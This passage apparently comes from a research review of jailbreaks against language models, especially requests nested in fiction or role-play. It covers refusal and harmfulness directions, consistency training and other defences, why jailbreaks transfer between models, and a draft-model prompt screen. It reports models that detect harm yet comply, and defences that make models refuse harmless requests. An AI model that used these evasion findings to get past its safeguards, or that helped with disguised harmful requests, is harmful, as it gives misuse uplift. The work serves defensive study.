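Developers' assessments of the newest models are more worrying. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic concludes that Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. It also reports that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, but gives no trial data. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its models as powerful, but it was also defending restrictions that frustrated paying customers, so the warning is less likely to have been mere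 advertising.

The laboratory trial doesn't refute this assessment, because it tested models from a year earlier and its participants were novices. Anthropic is also concerned about sophisticated actors, including states with existing weapons programmes, who would already have laboratories and trained staff. They would be better able to notice a wrong reagent or ask a useful follow-up question, so the obstacles that held back the undergraduates might hardly slow them down.

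The trial is a good reason not to infer uplift for novices from test scores alone. Before it began, leading models were outperforming experts on some biology tests, and experts and skilled forecasters predicted in a survey that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. For novices, the trial deserves more weight than a developer's capability tests, but only as evidence about mid-2025 models. For skilled users of 2026 models, Anthropic's assessment is more relevant, but it is weaker evidence because it lacks a published comparison with people working without the model.

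The jailbreak tax affects how far either kind of evidence applies to nested requests. When a jailbreak removes most of a model's ability, the uplift from the unguarded model greatly overstates the danger of a jailbroken answer. If role-play reduces a strong model's ability by only a few percent, a successful nested request gives the user nearly all the help the model could offer on that question.

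## Why a story around a request weakens refusal

The results of Kumar and colleagues do not establish why nested requests succeed so often. The story might hide the harm, so that the model treats the request as innocent, or the model might detect the harm and answer anyway. Developers would have to teach the model to recognise more harmful requests in the first case, but could build on what it already detects in the second. Experiments that read and edit the internal computations of open-weight models mostly point to the second explanation for role-play, though other jailbreaks seem to work differently.

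### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The two best-known explanations come from a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. According to the summary in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026), a model's helpfulness and safety objectives can compete, or its safety training can fail to generalise to new situations.

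The restaurant assistant from the soup example could fail in either way. It has learned both to write what customers ask for and to keep the recipe private. It can usually do both, but these objectives compete when a customer requests a realistic play about making the soup, and the assistant may include the recipe to make the play better. In mismatched generalisation, the assistant has learned to refuse customers who ask for the recipe, but its refusal training didn't include requests for a play. It can still write one because its pre-training included many plays and covered a much wider range of situations than its refusal training.

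Both explanations predict that nested requests will succeed more often than direct ones, so success rates can't distinguish between them. They differ more in what they imply about whether the model recognises the harm. If two objectives compete, the model must have some sign that the request is harmful. If training failed to generalise, the model may have missed the harm, or detected it without having learned to refuse in that setting.

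### Models that recognise a problem and help anyway

Meguimtsop and Acuna tested recognition simply by asking the models, using research misconduct, a much safer subject than weapons. They wrote 270 scenarios, each with one benign request and four requests for help with misconduct that ranged from openly dishonest to heavily disguised. They gave each request as an ordinary task to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and separately asked them whether carrying it out would be misconduct.

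Disguising the requests reduced refusal much more than recognition. The models recognised 98% of the most open requests as misconduct and 91% of the most disguised, but their refusal rate fell from 85% to 33%. Models also varied greatly in how often they helped with requests they recognised as misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of such requests and GPT-4o with 72.5%.

The models also labelled about a quarter of the benign requests as misconduct, so some of the apparent recognition was just suspicion. A direct question may also prompt a model to make a judgement that it doesn't make while doing the task. So Meguimtsop and Acuna warn that their test doesn't establish what a model represents internally when it writes an answer.

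*DeflectBench* (2026), a test that asks models to produce fallacious arguments, gives further evidence that the form of a request can matter more than its content. Refusal rates differed sharply among seven framings but hardly changed with the claim being argued. For Claude and GPT models, one framing lowered refusal by more than 1.1 on Cohen's h, a scale for differences between two proportions:

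h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

A fall in refusal from 90% to about 41% would give an h of 1.1. But the framings changed several features of the request at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

### What a refusal direction is

To find out what happens while a model processes a story, researchers have to examine its activations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. Just as two numbers can mark a point on a sheet of paper, a list of several thousand can mark a point in a space with several thousand dimensions.

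To find a refusal direction, researchers give a model a set of harmful requests, D⁺, and a set of harmless ones, D⁻. They average the activations h(x) for each set at the same layer and at the same place in the prompt, then subtract one average from the other. In the notation of Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, with the layer and position left out,

v = normalise( (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x) ),

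where the first sum runs over the harmful requests, the second runs over the harmless ones, and "normalise" scales the result to length 1.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that a single direction in a model's activations has a causal role in refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

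Suppose the restaurant assistant has only two activations, which average (4, 4) for requests it refuses and (1, 0) for requests it accepts. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly a request's activations point in that direction, we multiply the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then add the results.

| Request | Activations | Refusal signal | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction |
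|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for the recipe | (4, 3) | 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 | 0.96 |
| The same request inside a play | (4, −3) | 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 | 0 |

The play has turned the activations from almost parallel to the refusal direction to perpendicular to it, without changing their overall strength, since both arrows have length 5. The first number is still 4, so any information that it alone carries, such as the fact that the request is about soup, is still there. If an experimenter adds (3, 4) to the activations for the play, they become (7, 1), the refusal signal rises to 5, and the assistant refuses.

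Real activations separate less cleanly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), cosine similarity to the refusal direction averaged 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted.

### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Earlier researchers often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harm. If so, a jailbreak that weakened that direction would make the model represent the request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

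They compared activations at two places in the prompt, the end of the user's request and just after the markers that chat software adds to show that the model should now answer. The models' mistakes were useful because the decision did not match the harmfulness of the request. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted resembled other harmful requests. Just before the answer, they resembled harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern.

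To test for cause and effect, the team gave the models harmless instructions, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked whether each could cause harm. The models had to reply "Certainly" or "No", and normally replied "No". When the team pushed the activations along the harmfulness direction, the models began to reply "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. This difference suggests that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

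A model can therefore detect that a request is harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found that in some successful jailbreaks that placed the request inside a prepared text, the refusal signal was low but the harmfulness signal remained high. Some persuasion-based jailbreaks did lower the harmfulness signal, so those models apparently treated the request as harmless.

The harmfulness signal is also useful for detection. On persuasion jailbreaks that fooled Llama 3 8B, a detector built from the model's own harmfulness signal caught 65.0%, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 6.8%. But Llama Guard 3 did better when prepared texts fooled Qwen2 7B, catching 91.4% compared with 53.5% for the internal detector.

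Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. Findings about refusal from general requests are therefore probably safer to apply to CBRN requests than findings about how well a model recognises harm.

### How role-play changes the signals

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, applied these methods to role-play. They tested four open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on two public sets of general harmful requests. For each harmful request, they wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format but without the harmful goal. In the restaurant example, they might pair a request for the private soup recipe with a request for one the restaurant has published. They placed both requests in the same role-play. Because the story and topic are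 the same for both, most of the difference in the model's activations should reflect harm.

The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the direct requests, depending on the model and the test set. Inside role-play, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over four framings. Part of this drop may have occurred because, for three of the four models, only the direct version included a brief standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. The drop in refusals also doesn't mean an equal rise in harmful help, because a model can respond without refusing and still give nothing harmful.

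Chowdhury and colleagues then measured how much of the difference between harmful and benign requests survived the role-play. If r is the difference in average activations for direct requests and δ is the same difference inside role-play, the surviving share is

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r).

A ρ of 1 means the difference along r is as strong as before, and 0 means it has disappeared. Suppose again that there are two activations and r = (3, 4). If role-play changes the difference to (3, 3), then ρ = (9 + 12)/25 = 0.84. If it changes the difference to (1, 0), then ρ = 3/25 = 0.12.

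The measured values were close to these. The table shows results from the later layers of three of the models on one of the test sets.

| Place in the prompt | Role-play overturned the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | Not compared here |
| Just before the answer | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

When a jailbreak worked, the model's activations still clearly separated harmful from benign requests while it processed them, but most of that separation had gone by the point where the answer starts. Another method's automatically generated role-play prompts produced a similar pattern, so it isn't limited to the four framings the team wrote. Gemma showed the pattern too, and neither its direct nor its role-play prompts included the extra instruction.

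To test whether the lost difference matters, the team added it back to the activations just before the answer. At the best settings, the models again refused every harmful request in the groups where role-play had overturned refusal. This test was exploratory because the team used the same requests to measure the difference and to check its effect. In later experiments, the team used separate requests for the final check. Moving activations towards their average for prompts without part of the framing reduced harmful compliance in all four models, though less consistently for some versions of the role-play.

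However, these edits did not restore the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. One acted largely as a general push towards refusal, increasing refusals of benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. A safeguard of this kind would reject many harmless stories along with the harmful ones.

In Llama, the team traced part of the effect to a few attention heads, components that move information between tokens. When it replaced the outputs of three heads with outputs recorded without part of the framing, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points on held-out requests. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads didn't have this effect. In the reverse experiment, inserting the three heads' outputs from the fuller framing raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so other parts of the model must contribute. The team couldn't establish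 what the heads respond to, because the effects varied with the wording of the prompt.

In these results, the model detects the harm, but something prevents the detection from affecting its answer. This fits competing objectives well and is evidence against the idea that fiction works by hiding the request from the model. Mismatched generalisation is still possible, because refusal training may have taught the model to refuse harmful requests only in settings that resemble the training examples.

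### Evidence against a single mechanism

Other jailbreaks affect the harmfulness and refusal signals differently. Chua and colleagues measured both signals for three types of jailbreak that had succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B. The patterns were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
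| Automated rewording of the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Persona framing, the closest of the three to nested fiction, fits the role-play results. Rewording is harder to explain with a refusal direction alone, because the models complied even though the refusal signal was active. Both signals became strong for persona framing and rewording while the models wrote their answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the recognition came too late to change an answer the model had already begun.

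Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for a common mechanism across a much larger collection of 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether each attempt would succeed on five open-weight models. When the training data included examples of every method, the best probes were right at least 70% of the time on each model and more than 80% of the time on three. The team then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

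If all jailbreaks switched off refusal in the same way, a probe trained on nine methods should usually recognise the tenth. The probes' failure to do so is good evidence against a universal signature that is easy to detect. It is weaker evidence that the underlying mechanisms have nothing in common, because a probe can learn incidental features of its training methods, such as their style, and then fail on a new method that shares a deeper cause. The probes were also limited to activations at the final token of each prompt.

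Refusal probably isn't a single direction either. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that families of directions can produce refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 refusal directions and found that pushing a model along different ones changed the kind of refusal it gave. For example, a model might cite its own inability under one direction and a different reason under another. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly distinguishes refusals due to missing knowledge from those due to danger. Adding the direction for either kind generally increased refusal, but by very different amounts in different model families. The two-dimensional picture is therefore a simplification, and it doesn't establish how far unrelated models share the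 same weakness.

### Training a model to resist the framing

If refusal fails because training covered too few settings, the obvious remedy is to train on more. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests a simple way to do this. Other researchers had introduced the method to reduce biases such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The team gave a model a direct request, kept its refusal, and trained the model to give the same reply when the request came with a jailbreak. They used only requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered under the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model.

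A few examples cut the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on a set of clearly harmful requests with both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. This supports mismatched generalisation, since the model could evidently learn to refuse in these settings from very little data.

The trained model also refused more harmless requests. The team's version of the method, which trains the model's activations rather than its words to match, had almost no effect on harmless requests but stopped fewer attacks. The table gives averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look suspicious.

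| What the training makes consistent | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Words | 5.7% | 75.5% |

The harmless sets contained only 191 requests in total, so the second column is imprecise. Irpan and colleagues also tried preference training, which makes one answer to a prompt more likely relative to another. They used the model's refusal of the direct request as the preferred answer and its reply to the jailbreak as the rejected one. This often stopped at least as many attacks as training on the refusal alone, but it reduced helpfulness more.

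The training data probably explains much of that loss. It contained no harmless requests inside jailbreak-style framings, so a model could do well in training by refusing whenever it saw such a framing. A restaurant assistant that had seen only plays designed to extract the recipe might refuse to write any play. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless examples would address the problem, but they didn't test it.

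Chua and colleagues took another approach with HARC, which trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to appear together. For a harmful request, the training penalty before the answer begins is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations point along the two directions, and m is the level each should reach. Suppose that m is 0.5 and that a story produces a harmfulness signal of 0.6 but a refusal signal of −0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.6, so training pushes the model to strengthen the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty pushes both signals down. HARC applies similar penalties while the model writes its answer, in case it recognises the harm only then.

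The table compares HARC with more familiar methods on DeepInception, the nested-fiction technique from 2023, and on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: nested fiction succeeds | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless requests refused | Qwen 2.5 7B: nested fiction succeeds | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 24.5% | 10.9% | 63.7% | 9.1% |
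| Imitating refusals | 9.0% | 23.9% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 48.8% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| HARC | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

HARC avoids the usual trade-off on these two measures, presumably because it strengthens refusal only where the model also detects harm. It therefore depends on detection, and requests disguised as code, which leave little harmfulness signal to strengthen, still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues didn't test attackers who know how HARC works and adapt to it. XSTest consists of plain requests, so a low refusal rate on it doesn't show that the model will still help with harmless fiction.

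Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, did face an adaptive attacker. Their method builds on the one that Irpan and colleagues tested. The model answers a jailbreak prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the direct request, scores each token of the answer. Training then reduces

log π(token | jailbreak prompt) − log π₀(token | direct request),

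averaged over the answers the model produces, where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the token and π₀ is the frozen copy's probability. The model therefore learns from its own current mistakes instead of copying a fixed set of refusals. Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, and the defences held about 99% of the time on 100 requests outside the training set. The three defended models were fairly small, with at most about 20 billion parameters.

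A simpler option for models that already recognise a problem is to tell them to assess each request before responding. When Meguimtsop and Acuna added this instruction, refusals of misconduct requests rose from 58% to 87%, while refusals of benign ones rose from 2% to 6%. The result may not hold for weapons requests inside fiction, but it is further evidence that models often fail to use judgement they have.

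Consistency training treats the story as irrelevant, which is right when the story is only a cover for the request. But sometimes the story changes what the user needs. Han and colleagues give a refusal to write a film scene about a scam as an example of success, though a screenwriter could reasonably want such a scene. A novelist's scene about a weapons laboratory needs tension and believable characters, but not a working procedure. Irpan and colleagues noticed that their trained Gemini model sometimes took part in a role-play while withholding the harmful information. For much fiction about weapons, that would be a better response than a flat refusal.

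## Why the same jailbreak works on different models

Most of the commercial models that Kumar and colleagues tested failed on nested requests, even though each company trains its own models to refuse, which could have given them different weaknesses. Experiments on single models help to explain how a story weakens refusal, but not why the same story works on models from unrelated companies.

The same jailbreak may work on different models because the companies' refusal training happens to have similar gaps, or because of a weakness in how language models represent text in general. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They give good evidence that similar representations help jailbreaks transfer, but weaker evidence that refusal training isn't the cause.

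### Measuring strength, similarity and transfer

The team tested 20 open-weight models: seven of Meta's Llama models, seven of Google's Gemma models and six of Alibaba's Qwen models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies, including personas, persuasion and ciphers, to 313 forbidden queries, for a total of 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge model from Souly and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1.

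The strength of a jailbreak prompt x on a model M is its mean score, and its success is its maximum score:

μ(x, M) = (1/10) Σ J(x, rᵢ)

δ(x, M) = max J(x, rᵢ)

Here r₁ to r₁₀ are the model's ten answers and J is the judge's score for an answer. Strength measures how reliably a prompt works, while success measures whether a persistent user would get at least one harmful answer. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 1, the strength is 0.1 but the success is 1. The difference matters because the scores for nearly one prompt in five included both 0 and 1.

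To compare two models, the team looked at how each represents harmless prompts. For every prompt, they found its nearest neighbours, the other prompts that produce the most similar activations in the same model. If E_A is the set of links between prompts and their neighbours in model A, and E_B is the same for model B, the similarity of the models is

S(A, B) = |E_A ∩ E_B| / |E_A ∪ E_B|,

the number of links that both models have, divided by the number of distinct links in total.

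The table shows an invented example with four harmless prompts and one neighbour each.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Film review | Restaurant review | Restaurant review |
| Restaurant review | Film review | Soup recipe |

Both models have the same first three links. Model A links the restaurant review to the other review, while model B links it to food. The models share three of the five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Real pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5. A score of 0.5 is more agreement than it sounds, because two models with equally many links reach it when they share two-thirds of each model's links.

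The last measure is how well a prompt's strength on a source model A predicts its success on a target model B. Let x⁺ be a random prompt that succeeds on B and x⁻ a random prompt that fails on B. The transfer AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is

AUROC(A → B) = P( μ(x⁺, A) > μ(x⁻, A) ),

with ties counting as half. It equals 1 if every prompt that succeeds on B was stronger on A than every prompt that fails on B, and 0.5 if strength on A is no better than a coin toss. Suppose that four prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 on A, and that only the first and third succeed on B. Of the four ways to pair a success with a failure, three put the success ahead (0.9 against 0.7, 0.9 against 0.2, and 0.4 against 0.2), so the AUROC is 0.75.

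### Strong jailbreaks and similar models

Strong jailbreaks transferred more reliably between models that represent text in similar ways, even though this similarity was measured using only harmless text. This suggests that a jailbreak prompt depends on general features of how a model organises text, and that models that organise text similarly will tend to respond to the prompt in the same way.

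This correlation does not by itself show that similar representations help jailbreaks transfer. Models from the same family tend to have both similar representations and similar refusal training, and either could give them similar weaknesses. When Angell and colleagues made models' representations more similar, jailbreaks transferred better between the models, which supports a causal explanation. But they did this for only three pairs of models, and the change may have affected more than similarity.

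A high AUROC also doesn't mean that jailbreaks usually work on the target. If only one prompt in 100 succeeds on B, and it is the strongest prompt on A, the AUROC is a perfect 1. The measure therefore can't by itself explain why most nested requests succeeded on so many commercial models.

Persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, which is the most relevant finding for nested fiction. Angell and colleagues suggest that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. Differences in ability may explain part of this gap. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Nearly any chat model can follow a story, but a small model that can't decode a cipher won't give a harmful answer, however weak its safeguards are.

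### Why text transfers between different internals

It may seem odd that unrelated models could share a weakness in their representations, since their activations have little in common number by number. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a simple model to show how this can happen. A network turns a text x into activations φ(x), then multiplies them by weights w to get an output:

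f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network stores the same activations in a rotated form and reverses the rotation when it computes the output. The two networks give the same output for every text, so any change to the text has the same effect on both. But if an experimenter adds the same change d directly to both networks' activations, the first network's output changes by w · d and the second's by w · (Qd), where Q is the reverse rotation. If w and d are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first output changes by 1 and the second doesn't change.

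In a space with H dimensions, a random rotation leaves on average about √(2/(πH)) of the original effect, ignoring sign, which is roughly 1% when H is 4,096. Jailbreaks that act directly on activations should therefore rarely transfer between models, while text jailbreaks can.

The team's experiments mostly agree with this. When they optimised a set of artificial activations to jailbreak one language model, the activations almost always failed on other models with activations of the same size. They did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama 3 model, whose activations were still closely aligned. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for any two versions but below 0.05 for independently developed models.

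The same reasoning may explain why jailbreaks hidden in images transfer poorly. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* covers more than 40 models that accept both images and text and reports little or no transfer in most settings. In many such models, a separate component converts the image into activations for the language model, so an image acts more like a direct change to activations than like text.

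The nearest-neighbour measure suits this problem because rotating a model's activations changes their values but not the distances between prompts. Two models can therefore have nearly unrelated activations and still place the same prompts close together.

A nested story consists entirely of text, so it belongs to the class of jailbreaks that can transfer between models, though a given story may not. In tests by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, the success rate of a single text attack ranged from 0% to 100% across the models it was not built for.

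### The push away from refusal

Another way to predict transfer is to measure what a jailbreak does inside the model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) did this for adversarial suffixes in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. These suffixes are strings of apparent nonsense that a computer search finds and an attacker adds to the end of a request. On each of four open-weight models, the researchers generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

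Their main measure is the suffix push, the amount by which a suffix weakens the refusal signal:

push = (a · v) − (a′ · v),

where v is the refusal direction, a is the model's activations for the plain request, and a′ is its activations for the request with the suffix. They also measured the orthogonal shift, the size of the change at right angles to v.

In the restaurant example, the play has the role of the suffix. It changed the activations from (4, 3) to (4, −3) and lowered the refusal signal from 4.8 to 0, so the push is 4.8. The activations moved a distance of 6 in total, so by Pythagoras the orthogonal shift is √(6² − 4.8²) = 3.6.

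A larger push correlated with more successful transfer between requests on all four models. When all the factors were considered together, push was the strongest predictor on three models. On the fourth, Vicuna, push mattered less than how strongly the plain request activated the refusal direction. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which changed sign from model to model. Similarity of meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation.

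Evidence about transfer between models is more limited, because the detailed analysis covers only one pair, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For suffixes built on Llama and tried on Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, with the other factors at their averages. That would raise a 10% chance of success to about 30%. For suffixes built on Qwen and tried on Llama, successes were so rare that the team found no significant predictors.

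Similarity alone can't explain why suffixes transferred better in one direction, because S(A, B) is the same in both. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned of the two models, and a suffix that overcomes its stronger refusals may be more than strong enough for a less aligned model. A theory of transfer therefore needs to include the strength of the jailbreak and the resistance of the target as well as the similarity of the models.

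The two studies are compatible. If two models organise text in the same way, a prompt that pushes one away from refusal will probably push the other away too. Neither study tests this link directly, and a readable story may not work the same way as a nonsense suffix. However, Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play has similar effects inside three unrelated models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

### Is the flaw deeper than safety training?

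Angell and colleagues go further and conclude from their results that transfer is a consequence of aligned representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training". They recommend external classifiers because they doubt that training the model itself can solve the problem.

The study's main evidence doesn't fully distinguish between the two explanations. All 20 models were chat models that had already learned to refuse, so the similarity scores could partly reflect post-training. None had more than 70 billion parameters. The findings also pool many strategies, so they don't show how much similarity matters for nested fiction. The models ran without external classifiers, so the study can't show whether the same prompts would transfer to products that use them.

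Irpan and colleagues used refusal training with a modest number of extra examples to make Gemini 2.5 Flash much harder to jailbreak. Pre-training may create the conditions for a shared weakness, but post-training can evidently remove much of it. The added training also makes models refuse harmless requests more often.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether safety measures taken while a model's representations form can correct a flaw in them. Models that received such measures earlier in pre-training separated safe from unsafe content more clearly in their activations. But when the models generated answers normally, the timing made no noticeable difference to how easily adversarial suffixes jailbroke them. Timing mattered only with a special, safer method of generating answers, and then a later start worked better. Clearer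 representations of harm were apparently not enough to make the models more resistant, which fits the evidence that models can detect harm and still comply.

### What models have to share

Most explanations for transfer are based on something the models share, such as their training text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested some of these explanations with 150 small models of 1 billion parameters each. They used 25 "data recipes", which are different ways of selecting, filtering and mixing pre-training text. For each recipe, they took three models from separate pre-training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions and data order. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

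Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The team then correlated the non-refusal rates of every pair of models. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, even identical models would not correlate perfectly, so the team corrected for this:

corrected r = r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B),

where r is the measured correlation and ρ_A and ρ_B are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. If r is 0.72 and both reliabilities are 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.8.

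The table gives averages over all the recipes. The last column takes the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and compares how often they worked on the other.

| What the two models share before safety training | Corrected correlation | Success of one model's best prompts on the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pre-training run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 93.1% |
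| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% |

Two models trained on the same data in separate runs were barely more alike in their weaknesses than two models trained on different data. Even repeating a run with the same starting weights and data order produced models that correlated with the originals at only about 0.84, because tiny differences in computer arithmetic can change the course of training.

These results support part of the case for a deeper flaw. The models had the same safety training, but the pre-training run strongly affected which jailbreaks worked. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in one recipe's post-training, the advantage of sharing a pre-training run stayed almost the same, at 0.178 compared with 0.175.

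But transfer depends more on what separate runs share than on how they differ. The strongest prompts worked nearly as well on models with a different recipe and a different run, which agrees with the finding that strong jailbreaks transfer best. On a subset of prompts that combined 91 attack templates with 300 requests, the team removed the average effect of each template and each request. The gap between models that shared a run and models that shared only a recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the agreement between separate runs therefore comes from some templates being strong, and some requests being easy, on nearly every model.

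The choice of best template carried over less well. The best of the 91 templates on one model remained the best in 67% of cases after new safety training on the same base model, but in only 27% after a new pre-training run. This would explain how nested fiction in general could work on many models even though the most effective story differs between them.

The study has two important limits besides the small size of the models. It counts any non-refusal as a success, whether or not the answer gives harmful help. Its classifier also missed many refusals, so the average non-refusal rate of 52.8% falls to 27.8% after correction. Two of the researchers wrote labels by hand for four of the models, and these still showed that sharing a run made models' weaknesses more alike.

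### Causes that remain plausible

So far, researchers have found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer between models when it is stronger and when the models' representations are more similar. How far it pushes a model internally away from refusal also helps to predict transfer. These findings don't establish why models from competing companies would have similar representations or similar gaps in their refusals.

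Shared training text is the most obvious candidate explanation. Large models all learn from much of the public internet, which contains plenty of fiction in which characters explain how to do things. The results from Chang and colleagues count against a simple version of this idea, since matching the data recipe added only 0.032 to the correlation. But all their recipes produce models that write ordinary text, and models trained on different recipes may still learn much the same things about fiction. The experiment did not compare models trained with fiction to models trained without it.

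Similar refusal data could also matter. If most developers mainly collect plain requests and well-known attacks, their models may all learn too little about refusing requests nested inside a story. Results from the 150 small models don't rule this out, because the models compared across data recipes all had the same safety training. That shared training might account for some of the 0.779 correlation between models with nothing else in common. A better test would be to train models from one pre-training run on very different refusal data, then check whether they still failed on the same nested requests.

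Models may also become alike by learning from each other's outputs. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one in the same family, and text written by chatbots is now common on the web. Both could spread ways of answering, including bad ones, from one model to another. Nobody has shown how much this contributes to the weaknesses that commercial models share.

Finally, models might converge because they get better at the same task. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues cite the argument that representations become more alike as models grow. If that holds for the largest models, jailbreaks could transfer more easily as models improve, unless their safeguards improve faster. But attacks had low success rates against Claude Opus 4 in the Enkrypt AI study, so a capable model need not share the common weakness, although filters may have helped it.

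### Using transfer to screen prompts

If a jailbreak works on many models, a developer can try a suspicious prompt on a cheap model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, built a safeguard on this idea. A very small "draft" model writes several answers to each prompt, and a safety classifier checks each answer together with the prompt. The system blocks the prompt if

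(1/b) Σ ℓᵢ > τ,

where b is the number of drafts, ℓᵢ is 1 if the classifier labels draft i unsafe and 0 otherwise, and τ is a threshold. The team's main tests used 20 drafts and a threshold of 0.15, so the system blocked a prompt when at least four drafts were unsafe. Otherwise, it passed the prompt to the main model.

In the restaurant, a junior assistant would quickly write the requested play 20 times, and a checker would look for a recipe in the drafts, which the customer would never see. The junior assistant doesn't know the real recipe, but that hardly matters if the checker can recognise an attempt to give one.

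Cai and colleagues tested two draft models, with 125 million and 135 million parameters, in front of main models with up to 72 billion. The 125-million-parameter version reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt, and by an average of 17.4% compared with it reading the main model's finished answer. The second figure varied widely between attacks and models (standard deviation 44.7%), so the drafts were probably worse than the finished answers in some cases.

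Most of the improvement over reading only the prompt came from nonsense suffixes, where the average reduction was 57%. The reduction was only 7.7% for AutoDAN, an automated attack that produces readable prompts. Nested fiction is also readable, so the 7.7% figure is probably the better guide to it, even though persona-style jailbreaks transfer well.

Speed is the clearer advantage. Checking the drafts took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds for each attack the system caught, whereas waiting for the main model's full answer took more than five minutes in the slowest case. Ordinary prompts took less than 1% longer from start to finish.

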